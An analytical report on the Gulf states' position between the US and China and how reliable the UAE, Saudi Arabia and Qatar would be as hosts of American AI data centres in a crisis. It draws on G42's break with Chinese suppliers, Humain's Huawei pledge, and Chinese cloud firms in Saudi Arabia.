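# The Gulf states between Washington and Beijing, and their reliability as hosts of American AI compute in a crisis

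## What the Gulf states host, and what reliability in a crisis means

The United Arab Emirates (UAE), Saudi Arabia and Qatar are oil and gas monarchies that rely on the United States for their defence and for advanced AI chips. Most of their oil goes to Asia, and China is the region's largest trading partner. American technology companies are building large AI data centres in these states, including one of the biggest such projects outside the US. In a confrontation between the US and China, the countries hosting those data centres would have strong reasons not to break with either side. Nobody can know in advance how their rulers would act, but they have faced comparable choices over oil, air bases, weapons and payments, from the 1973 oil embargo to the Iran war that began in February 2026.

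### Hedging between a protector and a customer

Hedging means keeping useful ties with two rival powers so that a state can survive a break with either one, or the defeat of either one. Unlike a neutral state, a hedging state does serious business with both powers, and unlike an ally, it tries to keep either relationship from ruling out the other.

The Gulf states have different kinds of relationships with Washington and Beijing. An opinion article in The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, argues that they have spread their trade among many powers but still rely on the US for protection, because no other outside power can supply the same mix of intelligence, early warning, and air and naval forces. The US keeps troops at Al Dhafra Air Base outside Abu Dhabi, among other sites. The best AI chips are also American designs, and they reach the Gulf only with the US government's permission.

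China's influence in the Gulf comes from trade. *China and the Gulf states beyond the Iran war* (Meiton and Jerdén, 2026) puts China's 2024 trade with the Gulf Cooperation Council (GCC), which consists of the three states above plus Bahrain, Kuwait and Oman, at about $288 billion, up from $10 billion in 2000. The 2024 figure is an official Chinese one, and Asia House, a London think tank, estimates $257 billion. Even the lower estimate roughly equals the GCC's trade with the European Union, Britain and the US combined. The article in The National cites a US government estimate that 89 per cent of the crude and condensate (a light oil that comes up with natural gas) passing through the Strait of Hormuz in the first half of 2025 was bound for Asia. That share includes large purchases by India, Japan and South Korea as well as China's. China also needs the GCC states, which supply roughly a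 third of its crude imports.

Gulf states could replace their Chinese customers more easily than American missile defence. An exporter that lost its Chinese buyers could probably sell elsewhere at a lower price, but a state that lost American missile defence in the middle of a war would have nobody to turn to, since China, as Meiton and Jerdén describe it, stayed strikingly passive while its Gulf trading partners were under Iranian attack. This gives Washington more leverage than Beijing in an emergency, but it does not make the Gulf states dependable allies against China. Meiton and Jerdén also find that the war eroded Gulf trust in the US, and they expect the hedging to continue.

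Emirati officials deny that they are hedging on AI. "We are not hedging," the UAE's ambassador to Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, told an American technology conference in May 2026, according to Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026). The claim has some basis, since the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China in return for Nvidia chips and other American technology, as Reuters reported in *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. But the ambassador was talking about technology, to an audience from the country that licenses the chips. A state can commit to one chip supplier and still hedge in trade, arms and payments.

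### What runs today and what governments have announced

Electricity explains much of the Gulf's appeal to AI companies. Data centres are measured by the power they can draw, in megawatts or gigawatts (GW, a thousand megawatts). In the US, projects totalling about 2,300 GW are waiting for a grid connection, according to The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026). In the UAE, state-backed bodies plan the power stations, the lines and much of the demand together. Companies save time there more than money. Construction costs an estimated $11 million per megawatt in the UAE and $13 million in Saudi Arabia, compared with about $13 million in North America, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE, Saudi Arabia to add up to 3GW of data centre power* (2026).

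Most of the capacity that Gulf governments advertise does not exist yet. The National cites a Wood Mackenzie estimate that data centres in the UAE used about 3 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, including for ordinary cloud and corporate computing. That is an average draw of roughly 340 MW. The operating AI clusters with published figures are small. The Emirati telecoms company du has one of 5.1 MW with around 4,000 Nvidia chips and a newer one of just over 13 MW, according to Khaleej Times' *AI adoption and AI transformation creating very strong demand for cloud adoption* (2026).

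Stargate UAE, a $30 billion, 1 GW cluster, would be far larger. G42, Abu Dhabi's main AI company, is building it, and OpenAI and Oracle are to operate it. It is the first part of the planned 5 GW UAE-US AI Campus, and people often confuse the two. By August 2026 the builders had enclosed two 100 MW halls and were fitting them out, and an executive at Khazna, G42's data-centre subsidiary, hoped to hand capacity to customers before the end of the year, according to Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026).

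Official figures for this first step conflict. Zawya's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026) cites unnamed officials who promise 500 MW by the end of the year. The figure of 200 MW looks sounder because it matches the two halls and both Reuters and the ambassador gave it. In late October, The National still described the 200 MW as yet to come and said it was unclear how far the work had progressed. The rest of the first gigawatt may take about three years. The other 4 GW are still only planned. Several people familiar with the plans told Reuters that, after Iranian attacks during the war, Emirati officials began revising them to replace the single campus with a network of smaller sites.

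Microsoft's presence is older. In November 2025 the company said it had the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100 chips (a 2020 model) in the UAE and American licences to ship the equivalent of 60,400 more. It also announced a 200 MW expansion with G42, through Khazna. Microsoft puts its UAE spending from 2023 to 2029 at $15.2 billion, including more than $7.9 billion from 2026 onward, according to Khaleej Times' *Inside the UAE's $30 bn AI bet* (2026), a promotional piece. It plans to invest at least $10 billion across the Gulf by 2030, as Warner (2026) reported in *Microsoft doubles down on investment in the Gulf*. Some of its capacity will be in buildings owned by others, including a large data centre that du is developing with Microsoft as the main tenant. OpenAI's models also already run on chips in the UAE. An Abu Dhabi government pilot uses them to check food-import rules, and the state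 oil company ADNOC has signed up to use them across its operations, according to Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi Crown Prince meets OpenAI's Sam Altman* (2026).

The main builder in Saudi Arabia is Humain, an AI company founded in May 2025 under the Public Investment Fund, the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. Since 1 November 2026 the fund has held 51 per cent of Humain and the oil company Aramco 49 per cent, according to Arab News's *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure*. Humain already sells computing on Nvidia and AMD chips, and Adobe has agreed to move some work onto Humain's Qualcomm systems, according to TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin's Humain flexes its AI muscle* (2026). The TelecomTV article doesn't give the capacity of any of these systems in megawatts.

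In October 2026 Humain announced up to 84 MW of Nvidia systems. The first 14 MW, or about 6,000 chips, is planned from the end of 2026, and the other 70 MW from the middle of 2027. Of that 70 MW, which still awaits final agreements, 50 MW would serve an unnamed American client, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). At the same ratio of chips to power, Stargate UAE's first 200 MW would hold more than 80,000 chips.

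Humain has much larger targets of 1.7 GW in 2027, about 3 GW by 2030 and more than 6 GW by 2034, according to EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026). The October order would cover about a twentieth of the 2027 target. Humain's other projects include announced Saudi data centres with Elon Musk's AI company xAI and with Amazon. But the credit-rating agency S&P expects Saudi additions to arrive mostly late in the decade and Humain's projects to reach at most 1.9 GW by 2030.

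Qatar hosts the least AI compute. Semafor's *Gulf AI deals in 2025 reveal ambitious national strategies* (2025) reports that Qatar, which had already backed the American AI company Anthropic, launched its own AI company, Qai, in December 2025 with a $20 billion joint venture with the Canadian investor Brookfield. The venture may build in Qatar and in selected foreign markets. One of its large projects is at the Drax power station in northern England, where a first phase of up to 100 MW could open in early 2028, according to EnterpriseAM's *QIA and Brookfield back a GBP 2.5 bn data center* (2026). Because Qatar is only an investor in that project, it provides little evidence of Qatar's reliability as a host.

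### Host, owner and operator

These projects all involve hosted compute, meaning AI chips and data centres that are in one country but are owned, operated or mainly used by companies from another. The host is the state where the data centre is located, the owner is the company that owns the chips, and the operator is the company that runs them. Other parties may hold the buildings and supply the power. Stargate UAE shows how widely these roles can be divided among different parties.

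| Part | Who provides or uses it | Reach of Emirati law | Reach of American law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land | Abu Dhabi; Reuters places the site near Al Dhafra Air Base | Territory | No direct claim |
| Power | State-backed utilities; The National names Ewec and Taqa | Territory and nationality | No direct claim |
| Buildings | Khazna, which Khaleej Times identifies as a unit of G42 | Territory and nationality | Only through promises G42 made to get chips |
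| Chips | Nvidia is the supplier; Reuters names no owner | Territory; nationality too if the owner is Emirati | Export licence; nationality too if the owner is American |
| Operation | OpenAI and Oracle | Territory | Nationality |
| Users | Emirati agencies and companies, with foreign customers to follow | Territory and, for Emirati users, nationality | Through the operator and the licence conditions |

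The table draws on two principles of international law: the territorial principle, which lets a state regulate what happens on its soil, and the nationality principle, which lets it regulate what its citizens and companies do abroad. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how far the nationality principle extends American authority over the world's computing. They collected public information on 775 existing and planned data-centre projects in 123 countries outside the US, recorded each one's operator, and weighted the projects by investment value as a stand-in for computing power. American companies operated 18 per cent of the projects, but these accounted for 48 per cent of the total value. Among projects with reported AI uses, the American share of the value was 56 per cent.

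The review then added computing located in the US itself, which it put at 54 per cent of the world total. If American companies operate 48 per cent of the remaining 46 per cent, the US has a legal claim, through either location or operator, over about 76 per cent of the world's capacity (0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48). The estimate is rough because the review could not identify an operator for 36 per cent of the foreign investment value and probably undercounted Chinese projects. The data also end in the third quarter of 2024, before Stargate UAE and Humain were announced. Saudi Arabia was one of only five countries where the review found both American and Chinese operators. China also has laws that compel its companies to hand over data stored abroad, so a Chinese operator gives China a legal claim too.

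Richardson and colleagues stress that a legal claim is weaker than control. Control depends on enforcement, the company's cooperation and agreements with the host. If Washington lawfully ordered Oracle to cut off a customer in Abu Dhabi, Oracle would have strong reasons to obey, because its headquarters and much of its business are in the US. But Washington could not force an Emirati utility to restore power to a data center.

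The American claim is even weaker where no American company operates the site. The infrastructure company DataVolt will own and operate a planned campus in Neom, on the Saudi Red Sea coast, and the campus's first announced foreign customer is Nebius, a cloud company based in Amsterdam. The US would have to rely mainly on the export licences for the chips there.

### Four questions about reliability

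Crisis reliability is the chance that, during a confrontation, hosted compute keeps running for its intended users and nobody else. Several things can go wrong independently, so it helps to consider four questions separately.

Reliability in a crisis depends partly on whether the compute physically survives. In March 2026 Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon Web Services data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, although the host governments wanted to keep them open. Khazna says its own sites ran without a fault over the same period. Survival also depends on power, cooling and cables outside the site. Spreading chips across several sites makes them harder to destroy in one attack, but it reduces performance in large training runs, which work best when the chips are close together.

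Reliability depends partly on whether the host government lets a data centre keep running. A government can stop one without seizing it, by holding up visas for engineers, cutting the power on grounds of national need, or asking the operator to suspend work for one customer until the crisis passes. Emirati ministries and companies are to be among the heaviest users of Stargate UAE, so a general shutdown would also hurt the UAE, though one aimed only at foreign users would hurt it less.

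A reliable host must also keep the compute from a rival. Chips can be taken out of a data centre, and a Chinese company can rent computing through an intermediary without moving any chips. Someone with access to the machines might also copy a model's weights, the files that contain what it has learned. Keeping compute from a rival can conflict with keeping it intact and running, because a data centre that the host keeps running no matter what may be very useful to the rival, while a wrecked one is useless to it.

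Reliability also depends on whether computing capacity can still grow in a crisis. Existing machines may keep working while the next shipment waits for an American licence, a lender withdraws, or customers decide the region is too dangerous. After a Houthi attack on Riyadh's airport killed at least 13 people in October 2026, Saudi Arabia postponed to the following year the investment conference where it usually announces AI deals. Such a delay can hurt Humain's prospects even if its existing systems are undamaged.

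### Why speed changes the stakes

A failure does more harm when AI is advancing faster. A takeoff is a period in which AI speeds up its own development, as AI systems do a growing share of the research that produces their successors, and the successors do it faster. Developers need computing power both to train the new models and to run the AI systems that do the research. If AI made research four times as fast, a developer that lost all its computing power for six months would fall behind by two years of progress at the old pace. Researchers disagree on whether a takeoff would be that steep, or would happen at all. But a takeoff would not shorten repairs, which would still have to wait for grid connections, cooling plant and replacement chips. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September, six months after the March attacks, according to company updates reported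 by Reuters.

The Gulf's small share of the world's computing capacity limits the damage a crisis there could do for now. S&P expects the UAE and Saudi Arabia to add 2 to 3 GW by 2030, less than 2 per cent of world capacity measured by power, according to Khaleej Times. The full Abu Dhabi campus would raise that share. Losing all of this capacity would barely slow the American AI industry, but it could be serious for a company that had placed a large part of its newest chips there, particularly if its competitors had not.

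## G42's break with Chinese technology companies

G42, the company building Stargate UAE, used to depend on Chinese suppliers. Until 2023 it ran partly on equipment from Huawei, the Chinese telecoms manufacturer under American sanctions. It also had Chinese partners in medicine and owned shares in Chinese internet companies. Then American officials told Abu Dhabi to choose a side. Between June 2023 and April 2024, G42 promised to stop using Chinese hardware, said it had sold its Chinese investments, and brought in Microsoft as a shareholder. The episode is a close precedent for the choice a US-China confrontation would force on a host, because it also concerned AI computing.

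### Huawei equipment, Covid tests and ByteDance shares

G42 was founded in 2018 and its chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of the president. Bloomberg (2024) reported that his private investment firm, Royal Group, is G42's parent company. AI Now Institute's *Beyond Techwashing* describes G42 as the most prominent of the Emirati companies that act for the state in international politics. American officials therefore had reason to treat its Chinese contracts as more than ordinary business.

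Huawei and other Chinese companies helped build G42's "stack", the equipment and software on which its services ran, according to The New York Times' *Inside U.S. Efforts to Untangle an A.I. Giant's Ties to China* (2023). American intelligence agencies also examined Presight AI, a G42 subsidiary that sold police forces surveillance software nearly identical to products popular with the Chinese police.

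G42 also worked with Chinese medical companies during the pandemic. In 2020 it worked with BGI Genomics, a Chinese biotechnology company, to distribute Covid tests, and the Emirati government donated tens of thousands of them to Nevada. American officials warned Nevada not to hand them out because they feared that China might use the tests to collect Americans' genetic data. The newspaper cites no case of data reaching China this way. Also in 2020, G42 ran the final stage of trials for a vaccine made by the Chinese state company Sinopharm, and in March 2021 China's foreign minister announced that the two companies would produce it in Abu Dhabi.

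G42 also invested in China through 42XFund, a $10 billion technology fund it launched in 2022. EnterpriseAM reported that the fund had its headquarters in Shanghai and that a former head of strategic investments at the Chinese retailer JD.com ran the office there. Free Malaysia Today's *UAE's AI firm buys into ByteDance at US$220bil value* (2023) reported that the fund then bought more than $100 million of shares in ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, from existing investors. At a valuation of $220 billion, $100 million bought about 0.05% of the company, which presumably gave G42 no say in how it was run.

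### Peng Xiao and DarkMatter

Much of the American suspicion centred on G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao. He comes from China, studied in Hawaii and Washington in the 1990s and spent fifteen years at MicroStrategy, a software company in Virginia. He later gave up his American citizenship for Emirati citizenship. The CIA wrote a classified profile of him, though The New York Times could not establish its conclusions.

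In 2015 Xiao moved to the UAE to run the AI division of DarkMatter, an Emirati cybersecurity company, according to *How the CIA decided whether to allow the Emirates to acquire American*, the Belarusian news site Nasha Niva's retelling of a Wall Street Journal investigation. DarkMatter employed former staff of the US National Security Agency and helped the Emirati authorities spy on activists, journalists, foreign rivals and some Americans. In September 2021 three of its former American operatives agreed to pay a total of $1.685 million to avoid prosecution, according to *Deep diplomacy* (Gamie, 2026). These accounts put Xiao in charge of the AI business and do not connect him with the hacking. But Pegasus, a DarkMatter company he managed, signed an agreement with Huawei in 2017 to develop surveillance technology for police forces.

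Xiao was also connected to ToTok, a messaging app that became popular in the UAE in 2019. American intelligence agencies concluded that the Emirati government was using it to track users' movements and conversations. According to a 2019 American assessment cited by The New York Times, Chinese engineers helped create the app, and an Emirati company that Xiao ran stored its data. Company representatives denied that the app was built for spying.

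Most of this history concerns Emirati surveillance carried out with some Chinese help. It gave Washington grounds to doubt that Xiao's companies would be open about their activities, but it does not show that he would favour Beijing over Abu Dhabi.

### The demand to choose

A more serious allegation dates from 2022, when American spy agencies obtained intelligence that China had used G42 technology to extend the range of its air-to-air missiles. Sevastopulo (2025) reported this in the Financial Times article *China used Emirati tech to upgrade missiles, Biden spies claimed*, citing six people familiar with the intelligence. Two said the technology had gone to Huawei, and two said it involved software to optimise the missiles' flight.

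All six sources are anonymous and were describing what the agencies believed. A few American officials were more cautious about the intelligence, and officials disagreed about whether G42 knew of any military use. The newspaper found no evidence that the transfer would have broken a law. G42 rejected the allegations as "false and defamatory" and called the claim that it had leaked technology to Huawei, its own supplier, baseless. Huawei called the claim "entirely untrue". The report is strong evidence that Washington was worried but weaker evidence of what G42 did. It covers the period before the break, so it cannot show whether the break worked.

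According to Sevastopulo, the intelligence set off a fierce debate in the Biden administration over whether to offer the UAE more cooperation on AI if it stopped working with China. In the spring of 2023 Alan Estevez, a senior Commerce Department official, told Sheikh Tahnoon in Abu Dhabi that the Emirates could no longer use both American and Chinese technology, according to Nasha Niva's retelling. When the sheikh visited the US in June, officials gave him a list of demands that included an independent audit of G42, and he agreed to them. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, brought up G42 with him at the White House. The CIA director and the commerce secretary discussed the company on their own trips to Abu Dhabi, and American officials mentioned possible sanctions.

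G42 says the change began earlier. An executive told The New York Times that the company had begun talks with Microsoft in late 2022 about replacing its infrastructure. He said it turned to the American chip companies Nvidia and Cerebras in 2023 to upgrade a supercomputer and move away from its existing suppliers, some of which provided Chinese hardware. G42 had a good commercial reason to switch because it wanted to train large AI models and the best chips for that were American. American pressure may also have been a cause, since Washington had been complaining about Huawei in the UAE for years.

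By December Xiao was publicly promising that G42 would wind down its relationship with Huawei and with other Chinese partners that might pose security risks (Fortune, 2023). To deepen its American partnerships, he said, "we simply cannot do much more with [previous] Chinese partners." He presented this as a condition of getting American technology and did not accuse the Chinese companies of wrongdoing. A company that dropped Chinese partners to gain access to American chips has less reason to keep such a promise if it loses that access.

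On 3 January 2024, a House committee on China asked the Commerce Department to consider trade limits on G42, saying the company worked extensively with China's "military, intelligence services and state-owned entities", according to *U.S. Lawmakers Push to Consider Trade Limits With A.I. Company* in The New York Times.

### Who took over the Chinese shares

In February 2024 42XFund said it had "divested from all its investments in China", according to the Financial Times article *Abu Dhabi AI group G42 sells its China stakes to appease US*. Two people with knowledge of the matter said the divestment included the ByteDance shares. The fund declined to discuss individual deals. Mike Gallagher, the Republican chairman of the House committee, welcomed the news, according to Export Compliance Daily's *UAE Firm Sells Chinese Investment Amid US Pressure* (2024).

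Five months later, Bloomberg reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that Lunate, an Abu Dhabi investment company, had taken over management of 42XFund. The fund still held stakes in units of Chinese companies, including ByteDance and JD.com. Lunate planned to hire a small team to help manage the stakes.

Lunate belongs to International Holding Company, a conglomerate that Sheikh Tahnoon chairs. Royal Group, his private firm and G42's parent, owns most of it. The Chinese holdings therefore left G42's management but stayed within Sheikh Tahnoon's companies. The two reports are consistent if "divested" mainly means a transfer from G42 to a sister company. If the fund had sold everything to outsiders, Lunate would have had no Chinese shares to manage. Some shares may have gone to outside buyers, but neither report names one.

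Nobody has published the terms that would show whether moving the shares to Lunate broke a promise. Bloomberg describes a secret 2023 deal in which G42 agreed with the Biden administration to turn away from Beijing, but says it is unclear exactly what the company promised to do with its Chinese assets. The transfer may have been enough if the aim was to keep Chinese investors and partners away from G42's chips, but it achieved very little if the aim was to end Sheikh Tahnoon's financial interest in Chinese technology.

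### Microsoft's money and board seat

In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. The agreement included a binding security framework that the companies drew up in consultation with the US and UAE governments, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Secret CIA mission reportedly boosted US-UAE AI cooperation*.

The White House wanted Microsoft to replace Huawei. Tarun Chhabra, its senior adviser on technology and security, called the effort to work with Microsoft instead "generally a positive development", Fortune (2024) reported. But some Pentagon officials doubted that G42 would ever separate completely from China, according to Bloomberg.

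Microsoft's investment in G42 gave it a reason to watch the company closely, since a scandal there would damage Microsoft's standing in Washington. Smith's seat on G42's board lets him see the decisions that come before it and object to them, but it doesn't let him see what happens at Lunate or Sheikh Tahnoon's other companies. The investment also made Microsoft a poor choice as an impartial inspector, because a finding against G42 would have put that investment and Microsoft's Gulf business at risk.

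### The CIA officer in Abu Dhabi

Some American officials did not trust G42's assurances, and the White House asked the CIA for its own assessment. The Wall Street Journal reported in July 2026 that the agency had sent Jonny Gannon to Abu Dhabi in 2023 as station chief, with a job at the US embassy as cover. Gannon, a veteran officer whose rank was comparable to a two-star general's, was to find out whether Sheikh Tahnoon and G42 could be trusted with the most advanced American chips. Intercepted communications had shown that China hoped to use its relationship with G42 to steal American technology and algorithms, according to Adevărul's *Spionul american care a deschis porțile Emiratelor Arabe către tehnologia SUA*, a Romanian summary of the Journal's article. The intercepts were evidence of China's intentions but did not establish that G42 was willing to help.

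Gannon got on well with the sheikh, partly because they shared an interest in Brazilian jiu-jitsu, and advised him for more than six months on how to satisfy Washington. Xiao assured Gannon that Americans could visit G42's data centres and question its employees. When intelligence contradicted Xiao's promises, Gannon informally told G42 or the Emirati authorities, and the problems soon disappeared, according to Nasha Niva.

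G42 said that it had removed about $150 million worth of Huawei equipment from its systems. Gamie and NEWSru.co.il's *WSJ* both attribute the figure to the company's own presentation, although some summaries of the article repeat it as established fact. The figure is hard to interpret without knowing how much Huawei equipment G42 originally had. Cisco equipment replaced some of the Chinese machines, according to 环球时报's *无孔不入的间谍！美国媒体这篇报道，应引起警觉* (2026), a commentary by the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The commentary also argues that American spies found nothing beyond normal business between G42 and China, and that Washington was using security as a pretext to win sales for American companies.

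Gannon's hints probably made the clean-up faster, but they also weakened the test of G42's compliance. A company that learns what an inspector has found can end the forbidden contact or hide it better, and the two could look the same from Washington. The hints may also have shown the Emiratis which of their activities American intelligence could detect.

The Biden administration disagreed internally about what to conclude. Brett McGurk, its Middle East adviser, argued that if the US shut the UAE out, it would drive the country towards China and lose an important partner against terrorism. Maher Bitar, another national security official, feared that Gannon was overlooking clear evidence of duplicity and had grown too close to his hosts. Supporters of cooperation on the National Security Council distrusted the assessments of the CIA's own analysts and called Gannon for his personal opinion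 instead, according to Nasha Niva. If so, part of the White House was relying on one officer who was friendly with the people he was assessing.

In June 2024 Gannon flew to Washington with Sheikh Tahnoon. American and Emirati officials met at the sheikh's estate in Virginia, where Xiao gave a presentation on DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer that few people in Washington then took seriously. He warned that Chinese models could soon threaten the American lead unless the US worked with G42. The Americans began arguing among themselves. Seven months later DeepSeek released a model that shocked the American industry and made Xiao's warning seem much more credible.

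The presentation also shows that G42's Chinese connections gave Abu Dhabi leverage in the negotiations. Supporters of the deal in Washington feared losing the UAE to Beijing only because the UAE had an alternative to the United States. Keeping ties with both countries helped Abu Dhabi get good terms for giving up some of its ties to China.

Two people who favoured or eased the deal later went into related business. Gannon left the CIA in 2025, now introduces American companies to Emirati officials and has sought G42 as a client, according to Gamie, whose article is hostile to the UAE. McGurk became an adviser to Cisco, a partner in Stargate UAE. These roles make their favourable view of G42 less useful as independent evidence, though they do not show that either man judged the company dishonestly in 2024.

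### How outsiders can check G42's compliance

The independent audit that Washington demanded in 2023 would be the best evidence that G42 had changed. Sheikh Tahnoon agreed to outside compliance checks, according to NDTV. But the summaries of the Journal's article don't name an auditor or report any findings, so outsiders cannot tell how thorough the checks were.

G42 now manages its American chips under a set of technical controls and compliance rules that it calls the Regulated Technology Environment. According to Khaleej Times' *US approves advanced AI chip sale to UAE company G42* (2025), the system governs the chips that the US licensed for G42 in November 2025, and the company says it has approval under Commerce Department guidelines. The article repeats G42's praise for the system but does not explain who inspects the machines, how often, or what happens after a violation.

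In February 2026 G42 announced an additional "assurance" framework with two more specific tools, cryptographic tracking and end-user checks. Cryptographic tracking usually relies on a secret key stored inside a chip or server. The machine signs messages with the key, and a remote inspector can use the signature to confirm that the registered machine is responding. If the machine stops responding, someone may have moved it, but it may also have failed or lost its connection. End-user checks are meant to identify who is actually renting the computing power.

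Jacob Helberg, an American under secretary of state, told a House committee that the system could give American policymakers "total transparency" about the clusters that G42 owns and uses, according to Combs in *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work*. He also called it a voluntary pilot. G42 announced only that it intends to develop and implement the system, so it would be a mistake to count it as a working safeguard.

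Even a complete version would have gaps. Tracking would help against smuggling, and end-user checks would help against disguised rentals if the ownership records were accurate. Neither would stop an employee with access from copying a model's weights, or reveal a software transfer like the one alleged in 2022. Both also depend on G42's cooperation. If Abu Dhabi stopped sharing the data in a crisis, Washington would know that something was wrong but could no longer monitor activity inside the building.

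### A change of side, or one company cleaned up

The case that G42 has really changed sides rests on what it would lose by going back. Its infrastructure now depends on American chips, an American company has a seat on its board, and OpenAI and Oracle are to operate its largest project. Returning to Huawei would mean rebuilding much of that infrastructure with less capable hardware. Washington has also come to trust G42 more. According to Middle East Eye, US officials were still hesitating in mid-2025 to sell chips directly to G42, Sheikh Tahnoon's company. By November they had approved such sales.

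The approvals are weaker evidence of G42's compliance than they appear, though, because security was not the only interest involved and the US government has not published its reasons for granting the licences. Days before Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Sheikh Tahnoon and his partners committed $500 million to a cryptocurrency company linked to the Trump family. The White House has denied any conflict of interest, according to Adevărul.

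G42's promise concerned its own systems, and the rest of the country has changed less. Roll Call (2022) reported that Huawei provided main elements of the UAE's technology infrastructure and that the US had spent years pressing the Emirates not to buy its equipment for 5G mobile networks. This reporting is too old to show how much Huawei equipment the Emirati networks use in 2026. The networks matter for hosted compute because foreign customers may depend on them to reach the data centres. Good encryption would protect the content of that traffic, but someone who controlled the network equipment might still be able to interrupt it.

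Other ties continued too. Lunate took over the Chinese shares, and American officials remained suspicious of Chinese activity at an Emirati port. Helberg told Congress that when Washington objected to transactions involving China, the UAE "has worked to address those concerns." He meant this as praise and added that most American partners raise similar worries, but his remark suggests that such transactions kept coming up after G42's break. A former senior American official told Middle East Eye, "I don't think the UAE is going to be loyal to the US."

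An earlier dispute helps to choose between these readings. In 2020 the US agreed to sell the UAE F-35 fighter jets, and Huawei's presence in the country became more contentious between the two governments. In December 2021 Emirati officials decided to abandon the purchase. Huawei was only one of the difficulties, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that offering advanced American technology is not enough by itself to get Abu Dhabi to meet American demands. In 2023 Washington made a narrower request, that G42 separate from its Chinese suppliers and investments, and offered chips that the UAE could not get elsewhere.

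The known costs of accepting were also small. If G42 had given up its Huawei equipment and ByteDance shares for nothing, it would have lost about $250 million based on published figures, a sixth of what Microsoft invested. It probably lost much less, since the shares appear to have stayed in the family business.

The evidence fits the second reading better. G42 seems to have substantially changed its hardware and partners, while Sheikh Tahnoon kept other Chinese interests outside the company. This suggests that G42 probably wouldn't hand American chips to a Chinese company, because doing so would endanger everything it gained from the deal. It is much less reassuring about what the UAE would do if Washington asked the whole state to break with China in a confrontation, because the UAE would then have to give up trade worth far more than the contracts it gave up for G42.

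## Humain and the Chinese cloud companies in Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia gained access to advanced American chips with a narrower public promise than the one G42 made in the UAE. In October 2025 Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, ruled out buying equipment from Huawei. His promise did not cover the rest of the kingdom, where Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance have cloud businesses or are building them. Humain can keep this promise while Chinese companies work with its owners and with the networks and contractors around it.

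### What Tareq Amin promised

Amin made the pledge at the Future Investment Initiative, an annual conference in Riyadh, while Humain was waiting for American permission to buy chips. Bloomberg's *Saudi AI Chief Vows to Avoid Huawei Tech* (2025) reports that he had given US officials detailed guarantees, including one that Humain would not buy Huawei equipment. "In our case, I will never do that," he said in the interview, which The Japan Times (2025) also carried. Washington approved Humain's first large chip purchase the following month.

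The pledge covers only Humain's purchases from Huawei. It doesn't cover equipment from other Chinese makers, Chinese software, Chinese contractors or, most importantly for computing power, Chinese customers. It also doesn't cover Humain's owners, the Public Investment Fund and Aramco, or the other companies they control. Amin's other guarantees may fill some of these gaps. The American Security Project, a Washington think tank, writes that Humain, like G42, pledged to divest from China. Amin's reported words don't go that far, since a company can refuse Huawei's servers and still have Chinese customers or investors.

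Humain has probably given up little so far by keeping its promise. No rival yet matches Nvidia's Blackwell chips for training AI models, according to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its AI buildout the Gulf controls* (2026), and the alternatives from AMD and Qualcomm need the same American approvals. But Huawei planned to offer its AI computing clusters to overseas cloud customers from 30 November 2026, according to Global Times' *Chinese cloud providers race to meet surging global AI demand* (2026). It also planned to show its large Atlas systems to Gulf buyers in December, according to Gulf News' *Beyond chatbots* (2026). Humain would find its promise harder to keep if Washington held up Nvidia shipments during a crisis and Huawei could deliver its own systems.

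### Chinese companies in the Saudi market

Huawei is the most established Chinese cloud company in Saudi Arabia. It set up its Saudi subsidiary in 2002 and later supported the rollout of 5G mobile networks, according to Huawei (2023). In September 2023 it opened a cloud region in Riyadh, a set of data centres from which it sells computing and storage to local customers over the networks of the Saudi carriers stc, Zain and Mobily. Huawei said it would serve the Middle East, Central Asia and Africa from Riyadh. Chinese infrastructure in the Gulf was still operating in June 2026, even as some Gulf AI companies turned to American partners, according to The Week's *How the Gulf has emerged the newest battleground in global AI race* (2026).

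Huawei has also found new Saudi partners since Amin's pledge. In July 2026 it agreed to work on AI, smart-city applications and IT infrastructure with Elm, a Saudi digital-services company, according to Zawya's *LEAP East Strengthens Asia-GCC Technology Corridor as Cross-Border Expansion Accelerates*. The Public Investment Fund kept a majority of Elm when it listed the company in 2022. Unless it has since sold those shares, the fund controls both Elm and Humain, the company that pledged to avoid Huawei.

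Alibaba entered Saudi Arabia through the Saudi Cloud Computing Company, a joint venture with stc and other Saudi investors that opened data centres in Riyadh in 2022. In 2026, The Week still listed Alibaba among the Chinese companies with a presence in the region. The expansion Alibaba announced that September includes the UAE but not Saudi Arabia, according to Global Times.

Tencent and ByteDance are newer and growing faster. Tencent announced its Saudi cloud region in 2025, committing more than $150 million, and obtained the highest class of Saudi cloud licence in 2026, according to Tencent Cloud (2026). TruKKer, a large freight platform, is moving its systems to that cloud region. In November Tencent was expanding its Riyadh infrastructure again (Jambi, 2026, *Tencent Cloud expands Riyadh infrastructure amid global AI growth*). ByteDance's cloud division, BytePlus, announced a partnership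 with Mobily in September to build its first physical cloud infrastructure in the Middle East (Warner, 2026, *Chinese tech companies plant deeper roots in Saudi Arabia*). BytePlus will use Mobily's existing data centres, according to Global Times.

These investments are modest next to Humain's plans. At the Saudi construction cost of about $13 million per megawatt, excluding chips, Tencent's $150 million would pay for 11 to 12 MW of data centre capacity. The kingdom's communications minister, Abdullah Alswaha, said in Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia is global AI hub connecting East and West* (2026) that the whole country had 467 MW of operating capacity in July 2026.

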